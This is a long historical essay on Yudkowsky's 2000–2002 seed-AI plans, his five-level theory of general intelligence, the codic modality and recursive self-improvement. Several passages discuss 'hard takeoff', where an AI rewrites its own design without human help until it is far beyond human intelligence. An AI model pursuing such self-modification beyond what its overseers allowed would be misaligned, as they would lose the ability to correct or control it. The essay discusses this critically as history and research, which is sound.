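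Deletion is a good test because it separates an AI that can form a concept from one that only uses concepts its programmers gave it. But the programmers would still choose a world that made the right concept obvious. An AI that redesigns itself would need to form concepts that nobody had thought of, in a domain where nobody could arrange the examples.

The second line of work was to give the AI free-form thoughts. The AI would begin with fixed patterns that had a few blanks, such as "the ___ ball will hit the ___ ball". With enough patterns, it could form simple plans and descriptions, at about the level of "See Spot run". Eventually it would need no patterns and could combine symbols as freely as people combine words in sentences.

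The third was deliberation, in which one thought leads to another. For example, the AI might picture a red ball rolling toward a blue one, which triggers the thought that the red ball will hit the blue one. That thought changes the picture so that the blue ball is moving, and the new picture triggers a thought about where the blue ball will go. The programmers would first arrange a single step like this, then a sequence of steps, and then let the AI produce sequences of its own.

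Yudkowsky expected the AI to deliberate with simple patterns first, then develop free-form thoughts, and then master "number". He guessed, optimistically, that it could learn tic-tac-toe once it deliberated by itself, even if its thoughts still followed fixed patterns and its programmers had written all its symbols. If that guess was too optimistic, the AI would also need enough patterns to make simple plans and the ability to form "three billiard balls" without help.

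An ordinary program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by checking every sequence of moves, of which there are at most 362,880. Yudkowsky's AI would have had to learn the game by thinking about it with general-purpose machinery. That would have been a much more meaningful result, but the early milestones were still far from an AI that could redesign itself.

### Three stages to the Singularity

These milestones belonged to the first of the new plan's three stages. In this stage, the AI would also improve its heuristics much as Eurisko had, without really understanding what it was doing.

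In the second stage, the AI would use its general intelligence to understand its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. Yudkowsky required its Friendliness, or lasting benevolence, to be structurally complete before it did this. In the third stage, people would mostly teach the AI rather than program it. They would bring its skills, especially in design, up to human level, or give it more hardware, until it reached the Singularity. He expected this stage to go faster than the first two.

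Yudkowsky reserved the term "hard takeoff" for self-improvement that needs no significant further human help and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. He thought it would probably start after the AI had a humanlike form of intelligence but well before the AI was as intelligent as a person. But for safety, he wanted the team to assume that a hard takeoff could start in either of the first two stages.

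The new plan was more technical than the old one, but it had no dates and many gaps. Yudkowsky left out how the AI would form and retrieve memories, how its senses would work, and how it would tell facts from hypothetical situations and goals. He also left out "quite a few things" that had to happen before the first two milestones. The list described useful tests of progress, but not how to build a program that would pass them.

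### What the Institute built

The Institute launched the Flare project in late July 2001 under the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin. Singularity Institute (2001) hoped to write the first line of code in late August and thought work on the AI would probably begin before Flare was ready. Flare's website lists a team of five, including Yudkowsky, but still refers to a "current proposed design". SourceForge, which hosted Flare, shows no release, and Timelines dates the project's official cancellation to 2003.

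The same chronology records papers, mailing lists and the Flare project for 2000 to 2003, but no AI program. In April 2003, Yudkowsky was still looking for "extremely bright programmers".

The Singularity Institute had very little money. It began accepting tax-deductible donations in April 2001 and depended entirely on individual donors. *The SIAI Voice*, its newsletter, sought donors in May 2004 to match up to $10,000 in contributions toward a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The first matching donor had pledged $2,000.

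## The five-level theory of general intelligence and its sources, 2000 to 2002

Yudkowsky explained the theory behind the Singularity Institute's new plan in three papers: "Coding a Transhuman AI 2" in May 2000, "General Intelligence and Seed AI" in 2001, and "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" in 2002. The theory divides a mind into five levels, from program code at the bottom to deliberate reasoning at the top. Each level uses the one below it.

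### How the theory changed

The 1998 draft had placed its domdules side by side, one for space, one for causes and so on. By April 2001 "Coding a Transhuman AI" had reached version 2.2. Yudkowsky summarized it on the Extropians list as a stack in which intelligence consists of thoughts, thoughts consist of concepts, concepts come from the senses, and the senses run on code. Programmers would write the bottom two levels, along with some supporting processes, and the AI would learn or invent most of the rest.

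"General Intelligence and Seed AI" continued this work under a new title, and its milestones called the parts of a thought "symbols". In 2002 Yudkowsky avoided that word. In AI, a symbol was usually a bare label, such as LIGHTBULB, that got its meaning only from links to other labels. If someone randomly renamed all of such a program's labels, nobody could tell whether G0025 had once meant "hamburger" or "chair". He wrote "concept" instead, meaning a pattern the mind abstracts from experience and can use to recognize or imagine things.

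Yudkowsky (2002), in *PAPER*, announced a draft of the third paper on 21 April. The draft was 382K, about twice the size of the first paper, and in it he named the theory "deliberative general intelligence". He claimed less than he had in May 2000, arguing only that his approach was different enough from earlier ones to be worth trying.

### The argument against a single principle

Yudkowsky thought AI had failed for fifty years because researchers kept looking for one simple principle behind intelligence. He called this the "Physicist's Paradigm" in April 2001 and "physics envy" a year later. Physicists can sometimes explain many phenomena with one equation, and AI researchers had hoped that logic, parallel networks or chance would explain the mind in the same way. Yudkowsky thought intelligence needed "lots and lots of major tricks".

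He based this argument on the work of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology. They wrote that evolution has no particular tendency to produce simple, general designs, so studying an organism is more like taking apart an unfamiliar machine than like doing physics. Its parts may differ greatly and make sense only through what they do together. Yudkowsky gave the example of the heart, without which an animal would die rather than just hunt slightly less well.

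Cosmides and Tooby also argued that all members of a species must share its complex organs. If an eye needed five genes, and each occurred independently in 20 percent of the population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study the machinery that all people share and that separates a human from an amoeba, and pay little attention to what makes one person slightly cleverer than another.

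He also blamed physics envy for researchers' neglect of Eurisko. He thought the field had treated it as a failed theory of intelligence and so had not reused its self-modifying heuristics, which could have helped tune other programs. He guessed that the secrecy of its code and the complexity of its design also contributed.

The argument shows that a human brain is complicated, but not that programmers must design a comparable machine part by part. Evolution is a simple process, which Yudkowsky described as design and testing with no intelligence at all, and a simple learning method might also build complicated machinery. Matt Gingell had raised this possibility the day after the first paper came out. He wanted to connect a powerful learning system to raw pixels and let it discover objects, causes and the use of its own limbs. Dan Fabulich, another member of the list, replied that this would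 take millions of years and plenty of trials, unless the builders could tell instantly how good each learning system was. How long it would take depends on the available computing power and how quickly the system learns, and neither man had figures for these.

### Why the levels are separate

| Level | What it contains | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Instructions and data; the human equivalent is neurons | Programmers write it |
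| Sensory modalities | Systems, such as vision, that extract features and hold mental images | Programmers design them, as evolution designed the human ones |
| Concepts | Reusable patterns, such as "red" or "light bulb" | The AI learns them from experience |
| Thoughts | Combinations of concepts that change a mental image | The AI invents them as it needs them |
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that explain, predict, plan or design | It develops out of the way thoughts lead to one another |

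Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level directly and leave out the levels beneath it. He asked readers to imagine researchers who want a machine to do arithmetic but don't know how a processor adds. They store every sum as a separate fact, such as twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven. They would need about 18 billion billion entries to cover every pair of 32-bit numbers. They might call this the "common-sense problem" for addition and start a worldwide project to type in the facts. A processor avoids the problem because it works one level down, with a few rules for combining bits.

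Yudkowsky thought mental images save a mind from the same trouble. If a cyclist overtakes a walker on the road to a village, the cyclist is now closer to the village. A program without images needs a rule for this and for countless similar cases, whereas a mind that can picture the road can see which of them is closer. He admitted that the comparison with addition was partly unfair and didn't prove that missing levels had caused AI's real difficulties.

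### Picturing a triangular light bulb

In his 2001 summary, Yudkowsky illustrated the levels with the phrase "green hotdog". The mind first pictures a hotdog, then applies "green" to it. The main example in the 2002 paper, a triangular light bulb, is harder. Yudkowsky asked readers to close their eyes and picture one immediately. He himself saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges in less than a second. Because a triangle is flat and a light bulb is not, his mind must have done more than add one idea to the other. He offered this as an illustration rather than evidence, since people can observe very little of how they form such images.

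The code of an AI that could do this would provide only the data structures and procedures that the higher levels use, with no instructions about triangles or light bulbs. Yudkowsky warned that good programmers would find this difficult, because they are trained to turn their own solution to a problem directly into code.

They would also have to deal with the difference between brains and computers. A neuron can fire only about 200 times a second, so whatever a person does in a second takes at most about 200 steps in a row, though trillions of connections can work at once. The brain might find its memories of light bulbs by comparing the current thought with every stored memory at the same time. A computer of 2002 did not have enough computing power for that, but it could perform very long sequences of steps. Yudkowsky suggested "fuzzy hashing", in which a long calculation turns each memory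 into a short code, and similar memories usually get the same code. The AI might still miss connections that are obvious to people and have to compensate with longer chains of reasoning.

### Sensory modalities

The next level holds the mental picture. Yudkowsky had already drawn on Marr's theory of vision, in which layers extract edges, then surfaces, then objects. To imagine a pyramid, however, the mind has to run this process in reverse, starting with a shape and filling in its surfaces and edges. Yudkowsky therefore added "feature controllers", which do the opposite of feature detectors.

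He drew support from research on mental imagery, especially that of the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn. Brain scans had shown that imagining something activates the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Ronald Finke and Marty Schmidt had found that imagined patterns can leave afterimages like those of real ones, though weaker. In cats, about ten million nerve fibers run from the visual cortex back to the relay area that sends it signals, while only about a million run forward.

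This is good evidence that imagining and seeing use some of the same parts of the brain. It is weaker evidence for feature controllers, because the backward connections could have other purposes. Yudkowsky acknowledged that neuroscientists had no agreed explanation for these connections and that their theories allowed for feature controllers but did not include them.

Yudkowsky took another lesson from the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on color. The colors of natural surfaces vary in five to seven independent ways, so human eyes, with three kinds of color receptor, can't distinguish them all. But measurements of daylight under 622 conditions showed that the light varies in only three ways: from light to dark, yellow to blue, and red to green. Three kinds of receptor are therefore just enough to correct for the light, which is why a lemon looks yellow both at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky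 concluded that a modality should above all find what stays the same when the view changes.

Human vision is very complex and nobody understood it well enough to copy, so he proposed three simpler modalities for an early AI: one for simulated billiard balls, one for a Go board of 100 by 100 points, and one for program code. The AI would receive accurate information about its small world, so it would not have to reconstruct solid objects from patterns of light. It could not picture a light bulb, but it might combine "red" with "group of three balls".

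This choice made the engineering easier but gave up much of the guidance the brain could provide. Nobody had tested whether an AI would learn from billiard balls or Go what a child learns from vision. Yudkowsky accepted that the plan relied heavily on his understanding of what the senses contribute to intelligence, but he argued that copying human vision without that understanding would be no safer.

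### Concepts

An AI must be able to use a concept such as "triangular" both to recognize triangular objects and to make an imagined object triangular. Yudkowsky explained this with a simpler concept, "red". Suppose an AI has to find the objects that open a lock, and all of them are red. It notices that their colors lie close together, and it stores the center of the cluster and how far the colors spread around it as the core, or "kernel", of the concept. The AI recognizes red by checking how close a new color is to the center. To imagine a red lemon, it sends the central color to the feature controller for color.

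The second task is harder. If the AI made every point of the lemon the same shade, it would get a flat, lemon-shaped red patch. It must change the surface color but keep the texture and curves.

In traditional logic, a category is a list of conditions that all its members meet. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch had found that people don't use categories this way, because they consider some members more typical than others. The linguist George Lakoff had collected many further cases that the traditional view can't explain. Yudkowsky's clusters fit these findings better, since a color near the center is a better example of red than one near the edge.

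"Triangular light bulb" requires more, because "triangular" must contribute its shape and not, for example, the color of the triangle that comes to mind. Yudkowsky listed three requirements for the format in which an AI stores its kernels. The AI must be able to use the kernels both to recognize and to imagine, the kernels must have enough internal structure to combine with one another, and the AI must be able to learn them from experience with a reasonable amount of computing. He thought that the difficulties multiply when one format has to meet all three requirements.

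Some concepts, such as "five", don't correspond to anything the senses detect. For "five", Yudkowsky used the test from his milestones, which pairs what the AI sees with a remembered group and passes only if nothing is left over on either side. A built-in counter would be much faster, but the AI could not take it apart, whereas it can change the pairing method. If it allows leftovers in the new group, the test becomes "five or more", and if it allows them in the remembered group, the test becomes "five or fewer". (Yudkowsky's paper reverses these two.) If it compares any two groups, it gets "the same number as".

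He planned to teach such concepts with puzzles. The AI would face a series of gates, each with four groups of balls, and would have to pick the group of five. It would pass by choosing correctly ten times in a row, which would happen by luck about once in a million attempts. Even so, if it took about the same time to examine each ball, it could pass with the wrong concept, "things-it-takes-about-20-milliseconds-to-understand". Psychologists had made a similar mistake with infants, who seemed to notice the number of objects in a picture but were responding to the total length of their outlines.

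The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou had already published one of the theory's main ideas in 1999. In his account, concepts come from perceptual experience, and people combine them to build mental images. Yudkowsky found Barsalou's paper while editing his own and gave him full credit. The idea is more plausible as an account of human thought because two people reached it separately, but their agreement doesn't show how to program it.

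### Thoughts and deliberation

A thought applies concepts to a mental image. In the phrase "triangular light bulb", "light bulb" first produces an image of a bulb, and "triangular" is then supposed to change its shape. The two shapes conflict because a triangle is flat and a bulb is solid. Yudkowsky guessed that the mind tries several concepts close to "triangle" at once, and that "pyramid" fits best.

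He took this kind of substitution from Copycat, a program by Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that solves analogies between strings of letters. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", how should "xyz" change? Replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet doesn't work, because nothing follows "z". One good answer is "wyz", which reverses the idea by replacing the first letter with the one before it. Copycat also pairs up the parts of two strings, a step that Yudkowsky's test for "five" relies on. But Hofstadter and Mitchell had given Copycat all its concepts and were not studying how a program could learn new ones.

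The pyramid then caused a second conflict. "Light bulb" had also supplied the knowledge that it was made of glass, so Yudkowsky noticed that its sharp edges could cut someone, and his mind smoothed them. He supposed that the image forms in stages, from general shape to fine detail, and that the mind settles most conflicts at the stage where they appear. He called this "holonic conflict resolution", after "holon", a word for something that is both a whole and a part.

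In Yudkowsky's theory, many background processes, which he called "sequiturs", suggest possible thoughts, and the mind keeps those that bear on its current images, questions or goals. For example, one process might detect that a new object fits a known concept. That often raises the question of why it fits, which directs attention to possible answers. Unlike a question, a goal influences what the AI does as well as what it thinks about.

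Yudkowsky's example ends with the finished image, but extending it shows what deliberation adds. Suppose an AI is trying to design a light bulb that will not roll off a table. It looks for what stops things from rolling and remembers that flat sides do. This leads to the thought "triangular light bulb" and then to the glass pyramid. The AI rounds the pyramid's sharp edges to make the bulb safer, but then has to check whether the rounder bulb will roll. If it will, the change has interfered with the original goal. Yudkowsky called such side effects "distant entanglements" and wanted the AI to consider them when judging how desirable an action was.

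Yudkowsky expected this kind of deliberation to be hard to disrupt. An AI thinking about the sentence "This sentence is false" would at first repeat the same thoughts, since the sentence is false if it is true and true if it is false. But it could notice the repetition, think about it, and work out that it would never end. He added that "we won't know whether it really works this way until we try it".

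### Four ways a model can match the world

A program can contain the word "hamburger" but no information about hamburgers, and the connection between the word and real hamburgers may exist only in the programmer's mind. Yudkowsky therefore defined four increasingly strict "bindings" between a model and reality. His simulated billiard table can illustrate them.

A **sensory** binding exists when something in the model corresponds to something in the world, such as a stored position that matches where the red ball is. A **predictive** binding exists when the model correctly predicts events, such as where the ball will stop. A **decisive** binding lets the AI predict the results of several possible actions, such as 20 ways of pushing the ball, and choose the best. A **manipulative** binding lets it start from a desired result and invent a series of actions that produces it.

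He considered the later bindings better tests because they are harder to fake. They also require different methods. An AI can try 20 possible pushes one by one, but there are 1.28 billion possible sequences of seven pushes. If the force of a push can take any value, the AI can't try every value, so it has to reason backward from the goal.

These definitions don't depend on the five levels, so researchers could use them to judge any AI. Their main limitation is that they don't measure how general a system is. Deep Blue, for example, had a decisive binding, but only to chess. Computing power also affects how much a machine can do by trying possibilities one by one. Deep Blue could have checked 1.28 billion sequences in less than seven seconds, if each took no longer to check than a chess position.

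### Fehlinger's objection

On 12 April 2001, Jim Fehlinger, who described himself as an amateur, asked the Extropians list how Yudkowsky's theory related to recent work on the brain. He couldn't tell whether the theory treated language as the material of intelligence or as a by-product. According to a passage Broderick quoted in reply, Fehlinger cited the neurobiologist Walter Freeman's view that the brain applies a lifetime's experience to each moment. On this view, a sentence can lead a listener with similar experience to recreate something like the speaker's state of mind, though it doesn't contain that whole state.

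Yudkowsky said he was "well out of" the old debate about symbols. When people asked whether his design was symbolic or connectionist (based on neural networks), he answered "No". He thought both schools expected far too much from one small part of the mind.

Two days later, Fehlinger objected that the question was far from settled and that the choice between symbols and networks was not the main point. Echoing the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, he argued that AI researchers should study the brain seriously, rather than dismiss it as an inconveniently "squishy" computer, because it was their only known example of general intelligence. He quoted at length from John McCrone's book *Going Inside*, which describes the brain as a system in constant motion. In a computer, a stored number stays the same until the program changes it. In McCrone's account, a brain cell's response becomes meaningful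 only after activity across the whole brain has settled, so it reflects the rest of the brain as well as the original stimulus. Fehlinger found the five levels "too static" by comparison. He also thought they came close to the mistake Yudkowsky had warned about, of giving part of a program an impressive name and assuming that it does what the name suggests.

Yudkowsky answered that his theory had four layers of behavior above the code, some designed and some emergent, that this was not static, and that he would accept another layer if necessary. This only partly answers Fehlinger, because a stack can have many layers and still pass information mainly in one direction. The 2002 paper gives a better answer because its feature controllers send information down through the same layers that send it up, and concepts influence how the mind groups what it sees. The paper also cites a great deal of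 brain research, but Yudkowsky still used the brain selectively, as a source of ideas for a design that would run on very different hardware.

Fehlinger also criticized the theory for treating emotions as weaknesses that an AI could do without. Yudkowsky agreed that a person without emotions would be stupid, but thought an AI could get the same benefits from reasoning. When Fehlinger raised the subject again on 18 April, Yudkowsky replied with ten links to his new pages on Friendly AI.

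A related question was whether a mind needs a body. The 2002 paper gives the AI a very simple one, a billiard ball that it can move around the table to press buttons. The AI could learn from the results of its actions, but it would have no hunger, pain or fatigue. If Fehlinger was right about the importance of emotion, this AI would lack something that shapes what people notice and remember.

### Whether networks could picture it

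Damien Broderick preferred a different model of the mind, based on Hopfield networks. A Hopfield network stores patterns as stable states. Given part of a pattern, it changes step by step until it settles into a nearby stable state. Broderick had argued in his doctoral dissertation, about 12 years earlier, that this was the most plausible model available. But he also asked how anyone could reproduce it in a program with existing components.

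Yudkowsky replied that such networks work well for problems with a single layer but lack the structure to picture a triangular light bulb. Such a network could complete a partial picture of a stored bulb, but a triangular bulb is a new object that takes its shape from one concept and its material from another.

Anders Sandberg, who was modeling memory with neural networks in Stockholm, agreed that a single Hopfield network was "rather boring" and thought the interesting results came from connecting several. In his own models of memory, two or more networks learned from each other, and his group had found ways for networks to represent combinations of features. A network that could imagine a triangular light bulb didn't seem impossible to him, although he thought keeping track of which features belong together would be complicated.

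Sandberg's reply is the strongest in the exchange on this point. Yudkowsky had identified a real weakness in one kind of network, but that weakness did not rule out larger systems of networks. He also had not shown that his own approach could do better, because he had no program that could combine the two concepts.

### What the theory left unspecified

Yudkowsky described the 2002 paper as "a descriptive rather than a constructive account". It explains what the parts of a mind should do, but not in enough detail to build them. The most important gap is the format for concepts. Yudkowsky said the fundamental challenge was to meet his three requirements together, but he offered only the cluster method for "red", which can't represent a relation between two features. He suspected that an AI would need a collection of methods for forming concepts, but did not list them.

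The steps above that level are even less precise. The paper doesn't specify which processes should suggest thoughts or how the AI should weigh one suggestion against another. Yudkowsky expected that checking images against a large store of concepts might require more computing power than anything else, but he gave no estimate. An AI could have all five levels and still not be intelligent if it generated mostly useless thoughts or needed an hour to find a relevant one.

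His plan for teaching the AI had a gap too. To solve the puzzles, the AI would already need to understand what a button was and which group of balls it belonged to. Yudkowsky suggested that programmers could write a few concepts by hand to get the AI started and let it replace them later. For lack of space, he did not explain how it would get from "five" to the general idea of number. He also left out moral reasoning, which he had covered a year earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. According to its abstract, that work describes the design features needed to make an AI benevolent.

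He thought the theory could be tested either by deriving new predictions about human minds and checking them against psychology and neuroscience, or by building an AI, which he intended to do as soon as the Institute found the money. Checking predictions would have been much cheaper, and it could have tested the theory's claims about the brain, such as the existence of feature controllers, before anyone wrote a large program that depended on them.

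## How a seed AI was to understand and rewrite its own code, 2000 to 2002

Yudkowsky's five levels describe a mind that could think about any subject. To become a seed AI, it would have to think about its own program, and he wanted it to improve that program by understanding it. Eurisko had changed its control loop without understanding it, and every change produced bugs. But human programmers understand code slowly and make many mistakes, so Yudkowsky still relied on giving the AI a sense for code, an idea he had held since the late 1990s. He called this sense a codic cortex in 2000 and a codic modality in 2002.

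### Perceiving code

The codic modality was meant only to perceive programs, though readers often assumed it would write them. As Yudkowsky put it in June 2000, the visual cortex doesn't design skyscrapers. Someone who looks at a knife sees a sharp edge first and thinks about its uses afterward. Likewise, the modality would report features of code, and the rest of the mind would decide what to do about them. The modality might even perceive that a program was elegant without having elegance as a goal.

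In a message of 24 May 2000, Yudkowsky used the example of a program that plays tic-tac-toe. A human programmer reads it line by line, works out which lines make decisions and which search through possible moves, and concludes that the whole program plays the game. This reasoning can be wrong. Unless the program is very small, the programmer also loses track of how the lines relate to its purpose, and ends up thinking about what the code is supposed to do instead of what it does. An AI with a codic modality would see all the code and its larger structures at once, up to the limits of its working memory.

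One way to build such a perception, he suggested, was to simulate each line on about a hundred typical or special inputs and a thousand random ones. The following line, which is not from his message, checks whether a player has filled the top row:

```
if top_left == top_middle == top_right != "empty": winner = top_left
```

If each square of a random board is equally likely to hold an X, an O or nothing, the condition is true for 2 boards in 27, or about 74 in a thousand. The trials would also show that only three squares affect the result. A complete program needs eight of these checks, for the rows, columns and diagonals, and the AI could perceive them through the modality as one pattern in eight positions. From that pattern it might form the concept of three in a row, and then the concept of tic-tac-toe. Yudkowsky thought that only an AI with the concept could do the reverse and picture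 new code to fit it.

Sampling a thousand random inputs would have about a 90 percent chance of missing an error that appears on one input in 10,000. Such misses matter less if perception only has to suggest ideas for the AI to check. In April 2002 Yudkowsky told Goertzel that the process that first notices a pattern can be simpler and sloppier than the one that verifies it.

By Yudkowsky's standard, an optimizing compiler isn't a codic modality, although the two would share some functions. A modality has to be part of a larger mind that forms concepts from what it perceives. A spreadsheet represents budgets very well, but it has no concepts about budgets. Deep Blue extracted features from individual chess positions, but as far as Yudkowsky knew, it did not look for features that recurred across the millions of positions in its search. Kasparov had no special sense for chess, but he had formed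 extremely powerful concepts about what he saw on the board with an ordinary visual cortex.

Dale Johnstone, another reader, had argued for giving the AI a visual cortex instead, because people would find it easier to debug. Yudkowsky's choice did make debugging harder, because programmers can check an AI's perception of a picture of a chair against their own, but they have no codic perceptions to compare with the AI's.

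### How it would know what code is for

In the days before Yudkowsky's message of 24 May, readers of "Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a" had tried to work out what he meant. Hal Finney compared the codic cortex to the "watchmakers" in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novels, animals that improve machines by instinct and can adjust a coffee maker to make the best coffee imaginable without ever having had coffee. Finney found the watchmakers utterly implausible, because improving a machine requires knowing what it does. He thought a fragment of a mind could make small local improvements to code, as existing software already did, but anything more would require a deep understanding of the code's purpose.

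Dan Fabulich replied that the rest of the AI would provide the purpose in rich detail, and that programmers would probably supply much of it by hand. He said the codic cortex would write code to the AI's specifications, which Matt Gingell thought sounded like a compiler. Billy Brown imagined a collection of specialized tools, including a system for modeling software components, a library of code generators, and several methods of evolving new code. The AI would give more running time to whichever methods had worked best.

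Brown's tools had a practical advantage, because programmers could add them one at a time and each would help a little. Yudkowsky answered the comparison with a compiler by explaining that the modality only perceives code. But this moved Finney's problem to the higher levels of the AI's mind, which would have to work out what the code was for.

On 24 May Gingell raised a version of O'Regan's 1999 objection, asking how an AI would tell improvements to itself from junk without external feedback. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky accepted that a young AI would have to concentrate on small parts of itself and that programmers would supply clear measures of how well those parts performed, which is external feedback. Programmers could time a procedure that retrieves memories, for example, but Yudkowsky had no such measure for the mind as a whole.

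Schoon (2001), in *Codic Cortex*, asked which part of the AI would recognize that two seemingly different problems are the same. For example, scheduling a school's classes is the same problem as coloring a diagram in which each class is a dot, lines join classes that share a teacher or a room, and no two joined dots can have the same color. Each color stands for an hour of the day, so any known method for coloring such diagrams will produce a timetable. If the codic modality only perceives code, this insight has to come from the concepts and thoughts above it, and the modality would leave out one of the most valuable things a good programmer does.

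Even the perceptual part was hard. The 2002 paper asks what features would let an AI see two programs for the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, as the same piece of code. One version calls itself:

```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2: return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

The other keeps a running pair of numbers:

```
def fib(n):
    a, b = 0, 1
    for i in range(n): a, b = b, a + b
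    return a
```

Both versions return 55 for the tenth number, so an AI could find that they agree by testing them on trial inputs. But to compute the thirtieth number, the first version makes about 2.7 million calls, while the second runs its loop 30 times. An AI that wants to improve its code has to see that the two have the same purpose but need very different amounts of computation.

A later web post, *Sensory modality for code*, tries to design such a modality. It proposes replacing each group of lines with a black box labeled with what the group does, then combining the boxes into larger ones. Its author got stuck on the labels, because they have to describe what the code does without describing how. No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing, but a codic modality would only need to succeed on most ordinary code, just as human vision works well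 on ordinary scenes and fails on some illusions.

Code may also fail Yudkowsky's own test for a good learning environment. When Goertzel wanted a young AI to learn from the internet, Yudkowsky objected that a modality needs an environment whose structure it can learn to perceive gradually. The web's simple patterns, such as links and directories, were too simple to be useful, and the useful ones were too complex to learn. Code is better in one respect, because programmers can write exercises of any difficulty, and Yudkowsky advised starting with an AI that could perceive a single function. But a tiny change to a program can alter everything it does, so programs that look alike may behave very differently.

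### Aisa and the word "I"

A seed AI also needs a model of itself as a thinker. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky explored this by asking when an imaginary AI called Aisa could legitimately say "I". A program that prints "I am thinking" because a programmer typed the sentence has no model of itself.

Suppose Aisa can sense when it uses a certain heuristic, such as "try the extreme cases first". It notices that the heuristic tends to come up in puzzles about numbers and often leads to quick answers. It can then predict when it will use the heuristic and what will follow, and can deliberately give the process more computing power when that would help. Aisa's model of itself now has what Yudkowsky called a manipulative binding, the strictest of his four tests of how well a model matches reality. He thought this was enough to make the statement "Aisa is using heuristic X" meaningful.

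Having a model of itself might not be enough for an AI to legitimately think "I am using heuristic X". Yudkowsky recalled Lenat's remark that Cyc knew there was a thing called Cyc, and that Cyc was a computer, but did not know that it was Cyc. Yudkowsky considered the word "I" legitimate when an AI's model of itself works differently from its model of an identical AI, and he thought the clearest difference was in planning.

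For example, Aisa might plan to replace its memory system in three steps: write a new one, convert its old memories, and switch over. The first step is useless unless Aisa later carries out the other two, so to decide whether to begin, it has to predict its own future actions, which depend on its own decisions. If a similar AI named Aileen had the same plan, Aisa could only predict that Aileen would use heuristic X, but it can plan to use heuristic X itself. Yudkowsky did not claim that this would make Aisa conscious or give it the moral or legal standing of a person.

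This definition is useful because it ties self-awareness to something an engineer could test. Self-modification makes the planning harder, though, because the first step of a plan may change the mind that has to carry out the rest. Aisa's self-knowledge is also shallow. It could know exactly when a heuristic works without knowing why, just as people can know that coffee helps them concentrate without knowing any neuroscience.

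### Evolution and deliberate design

Yudkowsky expected understanding to do better than blind search because evolution can accumulate many small improvements but can hardly ever make two changes that are harmful separately but helpful together. Evolution changes organisms at random and selects whole organisms based only on how they have fared so far.

His best example is the genetic code. DNA encodes proteins in three-letter words called codons. There are 64 codons but only 20 amino acids and a "stop" signal to represent, so many codons are redundant. Evolution could in principle reassign a spare codon to a new amino acid, which would make a wider range of proteins possible. But the change would damage every protein that already used that codon, unless millions of other changes occurred at the same moment. A programmer with the same problem would first replace every use of the spare codon,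 then give it a new meaning.

Yudkowsky wrote that evolution never refactors, the programmers' term for reorganizing existing code. He therefore expected the human mind to have a huge number of small optimizations but weaknesses in its overall design. Deliberate reasoning appeared so recently that the older parts of the brain have had little time to adapt to it. An AI's designers, however, could plan for general intelligence from the start and rebuild the lower levels to suit the higher ones.

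Simulated evolution could still help with small parts of the AI whose performance could be clearly scored. But Yudkowsky asked why anyone building an intelligent machine would rely on an unintelligent method to improve it. He accepted that the AI would at first be very weak and understand only small pieces of itself. Even then, it could do work that bores people, such as making thousands of minor adjustments.

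A change guided by understanding is likely to be better than a blind one, but evolution makes up for its bad steps by taking an enormous number of them. Yudkowsky acknowledged that evolution had probably put more design work into the lower levels of the brain than a programming team could put into an AI. Blind search can also win when trials take little computation and can be scored reliably. It does worst when many parts must change together, as they would if a seed AI redesigned its architecture.

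### Weak and strong self-improvement

In 2002 Yudkowsky gave a fuller answer to Hanson's historical comparisons by separating the process that makes improvements from the things it improves.

In a **weakly** self-improving process, the improver stays about the same. Human knowledge has grown faster and faster because each discovery makes others easier, but the ability of the brains making the discoveries has stayed roughly constant. The evolution of language opened new possibilities for further evolution, but the processes of mutation and selection did not improve. In a **strongly** self-improving process, the improvements make the improver more capable. Yudkowsky knew of no example in nature, and a seed AI would be the first such process.

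Yudkowsky accepted that, as in 1998, ruling out the historical comparisons gave him no evidence for rapid growth. Culture relied on human brains from the beginning, whereas a seed AI would start with very little intelligence, so its early progress might be slower than exponential even if its later progress was faster.

The boundary of strong self-improvement is also blurred. Writing, algebra and computers made people much better at research without changing their brains, so culture has to some extent improved the people who improve it. Eurisko fits the definition because its heuristics could improve the heuristics that did the improving, but it stalled.

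Yudkowsky used the term "self-encapsulation" for the way an AI gradually becomes the cause of its own parts. Suppose programmers write a procedure for retrieving memories and the AI later makes it faster. The AI is now partly responsible for that procedure. If the programmers then make the AI more intelligent in some other way, it may improve the procedure again. This second gain need not lead to a third. If the AI has taken over only 3 of its 100 components, the extra gains will be small compared with the programmers' own work. An AI could hardly reach the Transcend Point of the 1998 debate, where each gain would lead to another at least as large, before it had taken over much of its own design.

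In the 2001 milestones, Yudkowsky expected that once the AI could produce its own sequences of thoughts, those thoughts could begin to replace hand-written code in many places. At first they would only do the same jobs as the code. They would become slightly intelligent and adaptive later, as the AI learned harder concepts.

All this assumes that the programmers have already built a mind. Yudkowsky wrote in 2002 that recursive self-improvement was a result of seed AI, "not a cheap way to achieve AI", and that nobody could rely on an unintelligent core to make itself intelligent. Fabulich had wondered in 2000 whether Yudkowsky was claiming that transhuman AI would be the easy part once people had written an AI by hand. The 2002 paper comes close to this position and leaves the programmers the hard part, which is building that first AI.

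### The epochs of a seed AI

Yudkowsky thought that an AI would gradually become able to improve itself. He described several sequences of "epochs", and three of these sequences deal with an AI's work on its own code.

| Epoch | Understanding code | Improving itself | Sharing the work with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | It can rewrite code without changing the algorithm, as an optimizing compiler does | It applies fixed routines until they find nothing more to improve | It is no more help than an ordinary compiler |
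| Second | It can change an algorithm to fit simple beliefs about what the code is for | It can search for improvements, but small gains take huge amounts of computing power | It improves a few components but hardly speeds up the project |
| Third | It can connect simple measures of its own thinking to particular algorithms, so it can invent and test new ones | It usually sees many possible improvements, but only the programmers can open up new kinds | It does a significant share of the work, but progress depends on the programmers' creativity |
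| Fourth | It can trace its idea of intelligence through its own thinking down to its code and stored data | Its own improvements sometimes make it intelligent enough to see new kinds | It makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time |

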